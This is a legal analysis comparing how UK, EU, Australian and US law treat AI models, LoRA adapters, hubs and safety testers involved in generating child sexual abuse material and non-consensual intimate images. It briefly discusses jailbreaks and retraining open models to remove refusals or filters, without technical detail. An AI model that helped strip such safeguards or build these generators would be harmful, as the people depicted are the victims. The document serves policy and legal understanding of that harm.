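| Test of purpose | Somebody made or adapted the thing for creating CSAM | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant acted for that use |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |
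| Territory | Whole UK | England and Wales |

In both offenses, a "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, and it only has to facilitate the creation of the images. The offenses can therefore cover a LoRA adapter, even though it produces nothing by itself, as well as a full-size model or a website that runs either one.

### Generators of CSAM

The offense applies to generators of indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children. In England and Wales and in Northern Ireland, it also applies to generators of "prohibited images", a category for drawings, cartoons and other pictures that don't look like photographs. The Act's Scottish version leaves out prohibited images, so an adapter for abusive cartoons could fall within the offense in England but not in Scotland.

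Someone who downloads an adapter that a stranger made for abuse commits the possession offense even if they don't share the stranger's purpose and never run the file. They have a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, or that someone sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Suppliers can also use the first defense, but makers can't.

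The Act doesn't specify what state of mind the maker must have. But "for use" implies a purpose, and English courts presume that a serious offense requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly ruled that out. So the prosecution will probably have to prove that the maker intended the generator to be used for abuse images. A training set of abuse photographs would be strong evidence of that intent.

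A sentence of 12 months or more (six in Northern Ireland) also puts the offender on the sex offenders register.

In its May 2026 factsheet on the Act, the government acknowledged that fine-tuned models of this kind were "not currently illegal". Until ministers bring the offense into force, prosecutors have to rely on the older law about images, which probably doesn't cover a maker who used only ordinary photographs and generated nothing.

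The Act covers written instructions separately, by extending an existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating abuse images. This could include a tutorial that accompanies an adapter. The change had also not yet taken effect in August.

### Generators of intimate images

The intimate image offense takes its central definition from section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it a crime to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent. According to the wording quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and it must appear to show an adult in an intimate state.

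The prosecution must prove that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the tool, and that a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the defendant did so for it to be used to generate these images. It doesn't have to prove what the defendant intended. The government's human rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes this as strict liability. A maker who honestly thinks of a nudification app as a harmless joke is guilty if a reasonable person would consider that it was made to generate these images.

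It isn't clear whether "all the circumstances" include what the defendant knew. Suppose someone copies a hundred adapters from a site that is about to ban them and uploads them elsewhere without reading the descriptions. That person has supplied generators if a court considers only the files and their labels, but perhaps not if it also considers what the person had read.

Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers handling the bill in the House of Lords, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offense would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots whether or not the images are consensual. If an adult performer hired a programmer to build a generator of sexual images of herself, the programmer would therefore, on the face of it, be committing a crime.

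The programmer's defence is to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A company running a service for performers could check identity documents and accept only the account holder's face. But someone who publishes a nudification model for download loses control of it once the first copy is downloaded, and it is hard to see what steps would be enough.

The memorandum defends putting this burden on the defendant because defendants know what precautions they took, and the offense would be hard to use if prosecutors had to prove that there were none. This is reasonable for a company with records of its safeguards. It is harder to justify when liability is strict, since someone who meant no harm could go to prison for failing to prove that they took precautions. English courts sometimes read this kind of wording less strictly. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House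 of Lords was willing to read a drugs defense as requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence for it, after which the prosecution must disprove the defense. A court could do the same here.

Possessing or using the tool isn't itself an offense, although a user who makes an image without consent breaks section 66E. Making the tool is an offense even if the maker never shares it, so the offense covers a man who trains an adapter to make nudes of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop.

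The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, gives police guidance on this offense but not on the CSAM one. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can shape investigations but doesn't bind a court deciding what a reasonable person would think.

### Telling a fine-tune from its base model

English law has long used the phrase "made or adapted for use", including in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, where it helps define offensive weapons. A flick knife is made for injuring people, and a bottle is adapted for it when somebody breaks it for a fight. A kitchen knife is neither, but the Act can still cover it if the person carrying it intends to use it as a weapon.

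The CSAM offense doesn't cover a tool merely because its owner intends to misuse it. A general base model resembles a kitchen knife in that it isn't made for harm, so someone who downloads one to produce abuse images doesn't yet possess a CSAM generator, although producing an image, or trying to, is already a crime. Training the model further on abuse images resembles breaking a bottle to use as a weapon, because it adapts the model for abuse.

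This distinction is workable because fine-tuning tends to leave evidence of purpose. A developer who trains a model on billions of captioned pictures gives it a wide range of abilities, and the ability to sexualize a child may be an unwelcome by-product. Someone who picks 30 photographs of one child, captions them and names the resulting model has made choices that a jury can use to judge that person's purpose.

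According to the factsheet, the offense "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimize models specifically to create CSAM. But the Act contains no exemption for developers, and its definition includes neither "specifically" nor "primarily". Read literally, the definition covers a model made for both ordinary pornography and abuse images. A developer who knowingly kept abuse photographs in a training set couldn't safely rely on the factsheet.

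The intimate image offense depends on the defendant's purpose in making or supplying the tool, so two people can supply the same file and only one of them commit a crime. The developer of a general image editor presumably doesn't supply it for undressing people, even if the editor will do that on request. Someone who puts the same editor on a web page advertised as a clothes remover does supply it for that purpose.

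A service with a neutral name is harder to judge. If an operator's logs showed mostly sexual requests, as AI Forensics' did, and the operator changed nothing for months, a prosecutor could argue that it was now supplying the service for that use. The operator would reply that expecting misuse is different from supplying something for it. The ordinary meaning of the words supports that reply, but it would become less convincing the longer the operator ignored the logs.

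### Pornographic models, faces and combinations

A fine-tune that makes explicit pictures of invented adults probably falls outside the intimate image offense. The borrowed definition concerns a picture that appears to be of "the person", and the defense depends on that person's consent, which an invented adult cannot give or refuse. The offense could still apply if the maker advertises the model with fake nudes of actresses or explains how well it works with likeness adapters.

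The CSAM offense covers the same model only if its maker also meant it to generate images of children. Suspicious training captions like the ones Wagner and Cetinic found would be weak evidence of that intent, since software may have written them.

The hobbyist's adapter of a woman's face can facilitate fake nudes of her, but so can almost any accurate likeness adapter, so the case depends on the surrounding evidence. Sample pictures of her in a business suit and a description about film-making suggest an innocent purpose, while a paid request with explicit examples attached, or advice to pair the file with a pornographic model, suggests the adapter was built for abuse. It also matters that she isn't a public figure, because strangers have few innocent reasons to want a tool for generating images of her. But Hawkins and colleagues found few likeness models with openly sexual names, so prosecutors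 would often need messages or payment records as well as the public listing.

The CSAM offense can apply to a model trained on a child's face even if every training picture was a school portrait, though a parent's adapter for making birthday cards would remain lawful. The factsheet mentions training on "the likeness of a specific child" as one way offenders optimize models, and reports that the IWF found a web page linking to models of 128 named abuse victims.

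Two adapters can also be lawful separately and abusive together. Suppose one renders a particular woman's face and the other generates nude adults. Neither maker has committed an offense if both had innocent purposes and nothing in the circumstances suggests otherwise. The person who combines them is easier to reach:

- If they merge the two into a new model for producing nudes of her, they have made a thing for that use.
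- If they publish a preset that loads both files, the preset is information in electronic form that facilitates the images, and publishing it is a form of supply.
- If they load both files at home and generate a picture, it is doubtful that they have made a "thing" at all. Without her consent, though, they have broken section 66E.

A hub's recommendation system could also bring the files together by suggesting one adapter to people viewing the other, perhaps without anyone having chosen the combination. A prosecutor would then have to show that the hub itself supplies a service for making such images, which would be difficult if it recommends companion files for everything.

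### Hosts and safety testers

Both offenses have the same protection for internet services. The Act calls them "internet service providers", but its definition covers any service available over the internet, so a model hub qualifies. Under the Act's rules for intimate image generators, a host that stores a user's file commits no offense if it didn't know, when the user provided the file, that it was or contained a generator, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it knows. The protection doesn't apply if the user was acting under the host's authority or control.

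This protection covers storage, and separate provisions cover companies that merely carry or temporarily cache data. A hub that also runs the model for visitors would have to answer an intimate image charge another way, most likely by arguing that it doesn't supply the service for that use or that it took all reasonable steps. If a company commits either offense with the "consent or connivance" of a director or manager, that person is also guilty.

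The Act has a heavier offense for people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years, and this offense was also not in force in late August. A host that merely failed to notice abusive files wouldn't have the necessary intention.

Hub staff who test whether a suspicious adapter produces CSAM may possess an illegal tool and create an illegal image in the process. Both tool offenses have a defense for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Other defenses protect the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A hub's safety team might be able to use the crime-prevention defense, but it would have to prove its purpose, and the law on images would still apply to any images the test produced.

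A minister acknowledged this risk to testers in a November 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's solution is a power to create testing defenses by regulation. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defenses could cover offenses involving CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII. The Secretary of State authorizes each tester and sets conditions. The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. These defenses would not protect an independent researcher without authorization, however careful the research.

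### Acts abroad and prosecutions so far

A UK national or company can commit either offense abroad by doing something that would be an offense at home. A British hobbyist living in Spain could therefore face trial in England for uploading a nudification model. The Act doesn't extend this rule to foreigners acting abroad. To try one, a prosecutor would have to argue that part of the supply took place in England because people there could download the file, and then get the uploader into an English court.

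As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a prosecution under the intimate image tool offense. It applies only to conduct since 29 June, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about whether it works. The CSAM tool offense is not yet in force, so no one can be prosecuted under it.

The obstacles that slow prosecutions over abusive images will probably also slow prosecutions over the tools built to make them. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, difficulty getting platform data and national borders can hinder prosecutions over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. In a case against a tool's maker, prosecutors must also prove what the file was for, and the best evidence may be a listing that the host has already deleted.

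### The European Union and Australia

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, sets minimum standards that EU member states must write into their criminal law by 14 June 2027. One of its offenses is producing or manipulating material to make a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public. The offense applies only if the person did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause serious harm. Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least one year.

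Someone who makes a fake and keeps it commits no offense under the directive, and its reference to sexually explicit activities may exclude a fake nude of someone just standing. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter has produced a tool, not the material the directive describes. Member states must also punish aiding and abetting, but a prosecutor would normally have to show that the hobbyist knowingly helped someone else commit a crime. Member states may criminalize more than the directive requires. The EU's separate ban on nudification tools works through product regulation.

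The EU's minimum rules on CSAM are still set by a 2011 directive, which covers realistic synthetic images but not the models that make them. It also lets member states exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, provided there is no risk of dissemination and no pornographic material showing a real child was used to make them. An image from a fine-tune trained on abuse photographs would presumably fail the last condition.

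The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted to add offenses for AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse, and negotiations with the member states' governments began that month. The word "primarily" would make the offense narrower than the British one, so the maker of a dual-purpose model could more easily argue that it doesn't apply. Until member states have implemented a revised directive, EU law doesn't oblige them to criminalize the tool itself.

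Australia has criminalized part of this conduct since 2020, before image generators became popular. Section 474.23A of its federal Criminal Code makes it an offense to create, develop, alter, maintain or advertise an electronic service with the intention that people use it for child abuse material offenses. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times the British maximum, but the prosecution has to prove that intention. The wording covers a website that generates images for visitors, but it is less clear whether an adapter shared as a file counts as a "service".

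## What does the European Union's ban on nudification tools ask of each party?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems built to make NCII or CSAM, as well as general image systems that readily produce either and lack adequate safeguards. The ban is part of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that treats AI systems much as other EU laws treat toys or machinery. Regulators enforce it with orders and fines, and it creates no EU-wide criminal offense. The ban applies in all 27 member states without national legislation, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that EU law previously treated nudification mainly as a matter of content and privacy.

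The European Parliament and Council added the ban through Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the detail on the ban is in recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that open the regulation. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't override them.

The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. A provider develops a system and supplies it under their own name, and a deployer uses one under their own authority. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, either directly to a deployer or for one's own use.

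### What material the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba), which deals with NCII, covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The material is lawful if the person consents. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that consent to be explicit, informed and specific to "that generation or manipulation", so consent to one nude picture doesn't extend to another.

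Under recital 12, "realistic" refers to how the person is depicted, not to the scene, so a lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the moon counts but a cartoon of her doesn't. The recital also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A tool that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent therefore falls outside the ban.

Article 5(1b) adds an exception for editing material that is already intimate. Someone can brighten such a picture or change its background, provided the edit doesn't increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. A provider could claim that this exception covers face swaps, because putting a woman's face on a performer in an existing explicit video exposes nothing new and leaves the activity unchanged. A regulator would answer that the tool has generated a new depiction of an identifiable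 person. The regulator's answer is more convincing, since the recital's examples are minor edits such as adding a heading. Still, clearer wording would have avoided the dispute.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers CSAM, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The definition includes realistic images of invented children, so this ban doesn't require an identifiable victim, and consent is irrelevant. An exception applies where national law recognizes a "without right" defense. According to recital 13, this can cover police work and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to test it). Testers in countries without that defense can't rely on the exception.

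The difference between the two definitions matters for base models. A text-to-image model that wasn't trained on images of the woman in the example can't produce a recognizable nude of her until someone supplies her likeness. But the same model, as its developer published it, may be able to produce a realistic abuse image of an invented child.

### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) narrows both bans, and recital 12 confirms that providers may develop systems technically able to make such images. Supplying a system breaks the ban in only two cases. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This case is therefore easy to prove against a website that advertises undressing people, but harder to prove against someone who describes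 an abusive tool in neutral terms.

The second case doesn't depend on what the provider states. It has three conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Nobody has to make a "significant technical modification" to get that outcome.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

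Most of the image-editing models that AI Forensics tested seem to meet the first two conditions, since they undressed a computer-generated person on request and would presumably do the same with a photograph of a real one. A regulator would still want to repeat the request, because the Act does not specify how often an outcome must occur to count as reproducible. A model that complies once in a thousand attempts would produce about a thousand images from a million requests, but no individual user could count on getting one.

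One objection to the third condition is that "reasonable and adequate" is vague, so a provider can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a regulator. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) points out that a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a picture has consented, and expects companies to block too much because they fear enormous fines.

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. A general image editor doesn't need to determine consent, since it can refuse to undress anyone. Only a system intended for intimate images, such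 as a service for adult performers, has to collect and document consent.

Some of the vagueness remains. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts ones that sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and if the two conflict, the article prevails. The state of the art isn't a fixed standard either. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites OpenAI's and Google's blocking of requests as an example of existing safeguards, but notes that people can get around it. If the largest companies' filters sometimes fail, the law presumably can't demand perfection. Vagueness is a weak objection from a web service that checks nothing, but a much stronger one from a developer who publishes weights, because most of the measures in the recital run on the provider's own computers and don't apply to downloaded copies of the model.

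On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and it will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The new guidelines will complement its existing ones on prohibited practices. The Commission describes the existing guidelines as non-binding and says authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice. How the bans apply to weights, fine-tunes and hosts may therefore stay unsettled until a case reaches that court.

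### Is an adapter an AI system?

Both bans apply to an "AI system", but the hobbyist in the example uploaded only a LoRA adapter. According to a recital in the original 2024 Act, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act also sets separate duties for "general-purpose AI models", so lawmakers could have mentioned models in these bans, but they didn't.

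On that reading, a bare weights file falls outside the ban, and an adapter is even further from being a system because it does nothing without its base model. Alexandersson writes that the ban doesn't self-evidently cover distributing weights, but then describes the maker of an undressing adapter as the provider of a prohibited system and the upload as illegal.

Two arguments support a broader reading of the ban. The Act's exemption for open-source releases doesn't cover systems that Article 5 prohibits, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows, and recital 12 mentions "open-source releases", so lawmakers clearly expected the ban to reach some downloadable software. A provider could also easily evade a narrow definition by publishing a nudification tool's weights on one page and the program that runs them on another.

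But a downloadable release can include everything needed to run it, so these provisions would still have a use even if bare weights don't count as a system. Courts are also reluctant to stretch a definition when a breach can cost €35 million. The narrow reading is probably correct for a lone adapter with a neutral description. A package that combines an adapter, a base model and an interface is a system on any reading. An adapter published with a ready-made setup that loads it into a common program falls in between, and a regulator could reasonably argue that the uploader has supplied all the parts of a system.

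In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they did not think the adopted text clearly did.

The British offenses, by contrast, apply to any "thing" that facilitates the images, so the hobbyist's file might fall under a criminal offense in England without being a regulated product in France.

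### Is a free upload commercial?

Even if a court decides that the adapter is an AI system, placing it on the market still requires a commercial activity. Supplying it for free can be commercial, since companies often give away products for business reasons. The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its general handbook on EU product rules, bases the test on how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are and what the supplier intends. It concludes that occasional supplies by hobbyists shouldn't normally count as commercial.

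Most makers of likeness adapters would benefit from that. Half of the accounts identified by Hawkins and colleagues had uploaded only one "Celebrity" model. The account that had uploaded 975 is more likely to count as commercial, as is someone who regularly fills paid requests. The sums are small, but the test depends on the business context, not on profit.

A regulator could instead argue that the hobbyist put the adapter into service, because the definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention commerce, but that definition does require supply directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and those are the people most likely to download the adapter. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist who gives a complete nudification program to strangers for their private use may neither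 place it on the market nor put it into service. A court might well reject that result because the ban is meant to stop such tools from spreading, but it would have to depart from the ordinary meaning of the definitions.

### The user at home

The ban on use applies only when the deployer uses the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Someone who restores family photographs with an unsafe editor does not break the ban, even if the editor once produces a nude by accident. According to recital 12, bypassing a system's strong safeguards to make one does break it, if the Act applies to the person who does so.

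The ban probably doesn't apply to most users. Article 2(10) of the Act exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The user in the example, who generates images of the woman on a home computer, fits that description. Alexandersson calls such use a direct breach of the ban. He also expects national criminal law to deal with people who run these tools privately, and that describes the legal position better.

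The exclusion doesn't cover a person who sells the images, because that is professional activity. A person who posts them publicly for free might also lose it, since the Court of Justice has held that public posting falls outside a similar exemption in data protection law. A regulator could even argue that abusing someone else is never purely personal. But the word "non-professional" suggests that lawmakers wanted to exempt ordinary individuals, and they didn't change it when they added the new bans.

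This leaves private use to national criminal law, which recital 15 expressly preserves. Coverage is uneven. For example, the EU's directive on violence against women doesn't require member states to criminalize fakes that someone makes but doesn't share. For CSAM, INHOPE reports that the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on a revised criminal directive, which would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce such material. Lawmakers must still formally adopt it, and member states will then need time to write it into their own law.

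### Is the hub a provider, a distributor or neither?

A hub that only stores the adapter doesn't use it, and it isn't the provider because it doesn't develop it. The AI Act calls a company that passes on someone else's system a distributor, but the Act's duties for distributors apply only to "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 5 prohibits the first supply of a system, but not making it available afterward.

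If the hobbyist's upload isn't a commercial activity, the first commercial supply might be the hub's. On that reading, a hub that earns money from its website would have placed the system on the market by offering the file for download. The hub would reply that it only stores files at its users' request, and the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's hosting exemption intact. The hub probably has the better argument while it knows nothing about the file, but a detailed complaint would weaken its position under both laws.

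Hosted inference can make the hub's role easier to identify. If the hub offers its own image generator and lets visitors load any uploaded adapter into it, the hub has assembled a complete system from the generator, the base model and the adapter. It also supplies that system under its own name, which makes it a provider. It would then need safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and misuse is easy to foresee when the available adapters depict real people. Under Recital 12, providers that keep effective control of a system through a platform or web interface should do more, which could include monitoring and reporting misuse.

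Spaces on Hugging Face are a harder case, because users build the applications and publish them under their own names, while the company supplies the web address and often the processors. The builder looks like the provider, though many builders are hobbyists whose activity may not be commercial. A regulator could argue that Hugging Face supplies these applications as part of its business. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission said in July it was examining AI Forensics' findings, and that it pointed to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The reference to both laws leaves open which role the Commission thinks Hugging Face has.

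Running someone else's Space could also make the hub a deployer. But the ban applies to a deployer only if it acts for the purpose of making the prohibited material, and a hub that merely knows what visitors are doing doesn't obviously have that purpose.

Some websites contribute to the abuse without supplying any AI system. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on "gateway sites", which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. Since the app's operator supplies the system, the ban doesn't clearly apply to the people who run gateway sites, and the researchers want lawmakers to extend it to them.

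### Who answers when somebody removes the safeguards?

Köver writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing safeguards, creates a new system and is liable for it. Köver doesn't cite a provision for this. The obvious candidate is Article 25, under which a person who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can become its new provider, while the original provider stops being responsible for that specific system. But even after the 2026 amendments, the first paragraph of Article 25 applies only to high-risk systems, which are a separate category from prohibited systems such as nudification tools.

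The better legal basis is the general definition of a provider. Someone who retrains an open model so that it no longer refuses, adds an interface and supplies the result under their own name has developed a system. If that person also acts commercially, the ban applies to them without any help from Article 25. (A separate threshold, based on computing power, decides when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider, but it plays no part in Article 5.)

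Without Article 25, however, nothing automatically releases the original developer from responsibility. The developer's responsibility depends on whether the change was a "significant technical modification", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Retraining a model to undo its refusals is probably significant. Leaving out a separate filter may not be, and under recital 12, providers should consider foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant modification. In that case, the person who left out the filter and the developer who relied on it could both be responsible.

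Loading an adapter is hard to classify because it can take a few clicks, which suggests an insignificant change, but can also give the model an ability it never had. The new ability should matter more, because the Act's test is whether the system's own design, training and capabilities make the outcome foreseeable, and the developer didn't train the adapter. On this view, the developer in the example wouldn't be responsible for sexual images that depend on the hobbyist's adapter of the woman. The developer of an editing model that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph can't make this argument, because the user needs no adapter.

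All of this assumes that the developer supplied a system. A developer that published only weights can argue, like the hobbyist, that the ban doesn't apply. If it also offers the model through its own website or app, it can still make that argument about the weights, but not about the website or app.

During the negotiations, the German organization AlgorithmWatch warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers shouldn't be liable for misuse by third parties or for jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) if they take appropriate protective and corrective measures and their systems don't explicitly facilitate these images. Its *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* proposed that third parties who deliberately remove safeguards should be liable instead. In Köver's summary, making developers liable for every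 conceivable misuse would paralyze free research and leave the market to the few large corporations that already dominate it.

The final text reflects much of this. Safeguards need only be reasonable for the specific system, and under recital 12, the corrections a developer must make after someone circumvents them depend partly on whether the system is distributed as open source. A developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded, but it can publish a safer version and stop offering the old one. Developers still have to plan for easy and foreseeable circumvention, so they don't get the full protection that AlgorithmWatch wanted. That seems justified, because otherwise a developer could comply by adding a filter that it knew most users would leave out. Nobody has yet established which safeguards are reasonable for a model that anyone can alter, so a small developer has to guess.

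### Fines, regulators and the first days

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification service with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined no more than €350,000.

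Under this rule, a hobbyist who earned €200 a year from adapters, and whose uploads counted as a small business, would face a maximum fine of €14. Lawmakers presumably wanted to protect start-ups from ruinous penalties and didn't have this case in mind. For very small suppliers, orders to withdraw a tool and any other penalties that member states set may matter more than fines.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, is responsible. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on AI. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive powers over most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. It would normally supervise a large developer's own image generator, while a national authority would handle a hobbyist's fine-tune or a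 hub that runs other people's models.

The victim can complain to the competent authority, and the European Commission says individuals can also enforce the bans directly in court. The bans do not affect her rights under national law to protect her image and privacy.

Providers outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there, but the EU may struggle to make them. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have been taken down was governed by Estonian law. A single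 afternoon is too little evidence to call the ban a failure, and because the research covered websites, it doesn't show whether anyone has removed adapters from model hubs.

The Commission's first formal step was to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, none of which is a model hub, how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their services. It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act.

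## How far do United States laws on intimate images and child abuse reach?

United States federal law has no counterpart to the EU's ban or the British tool offenses. Federal statutes govern who may publish intimate images, who must remove them and, when they show children, who may make or keep them. Only states have passed laws that apply to the software itself. The broadest of these, Minnesota's, is on hold while courts consider whether it violates the First Amendment right to free speech.

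### Publishing an intimate image

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are computer-made or altered images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that it isn't a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery of a minor, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to gratify someone's sexual desire, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

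This Act does not make it a crime to create a forgery, so a user who generates fake nudes of the woman in the example and keeps them private commits no offense under it. The hobbyist who uploads the adapter doesn't either, because that publishes a model and not a picture.

A prosecutor could argue that the Act covers model weights, because its definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That definition comes, through another statute, from federal child abuse law. English law has nearly the same phrase, with the difficulties described earlier. The argument is weaker under the Act, because a forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole, and nobody can view model weights as an image. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025) reads the criminal provisions as aimed at people who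 post images. The Act does affect tools indirectly, because the court must order a convicted offender to forfeit property used to commit the crime, which could include a computer and any models on it.

If the hobbyist uses a realistic nude of the woman as a sample picture on the adapter's page, that picture is a forgery and posting it can be a crime, even though the Act does not cover the adapter itself.

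The Act's removal duty has the same gap. Since 19 May 2026, a "covered platform" has had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The woman could have the hobbyist's sample pictures removed within two days, but the adapter could stay up. A new picture made with it wouldn't be an identical copy, so she would have to report it separately.

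The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May. In September, the FTC used *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to invite people to report platforms that miss the deadline. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a case against a model hub.

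Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text partly supports that worry. A platform is immune from claims over removing a lawful picture in good faith but risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up, so deleting is safer whenever a report is doubtful. On a hub, though, a mistaken deletion usually removes only one sample picture.

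The woman still has no clear federal right to sue over a forgery. A 2022 statute lets people sue over the disclosure of intimate images, but it is doubtful whether it covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would remove that doubt by allowing lawsuits against people who knowingly share sexual forgeries and, in some circumstances, those who make, possess or solicit them. The Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law since. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the House of Representatives doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

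### Is a model hub a covered platform?

Under the Act, a covered platform is a website or app that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", such as messages, videos, images, games and audio files. The Act also covers services that publish nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business, whatever else they offer. The law firm ZwillGen calls the category broad.

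Civitai very likely qualifies, since users post images there as well as models. Hugging Face's status is less certain. Models aren't among the Act's examples, but the word "including" suggests that the list is incomplete, and a model that a user trained and uploaded is user-generated content in the ordinary sense. The company could argue that it primarily provides storage and computing for software developers, and that discussion pages don't make it a forum. Hugging Face is probably still covered, because it offers the public a searchable collection of other people's uploads.

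Even so, the removal duty would apply only to pictures on the site, including any intimate photographs in a training dataset. Images that a hosted model generates and returns to a single visitor are hard to describe as "published on" the platform. A hub that runs a nudification model could therefore comply with the duty while visitors keep using the model.

### Synthetic images of children

Federal child abuse law goes further and punishes possession as well as publication. Its definition of "child pornography" includes sexually explicit pictures that are made using a real minor, altered to show an identifiable minor, or computer-generated and indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor.

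The last category is constitutionally doubtful. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images because making them doesn't abuse a child. Congress adopted narrower wording in 2003, but the same objection applies when the child is invented. The Court left in place the ban on altered pictures of real children, and several appeals courts have since upheld it. Someone who uses a likeness adapter to make sexually explicit images of a real child can therefore be prosecuted for the ordinary CSAM offenses, even if they never share the images.

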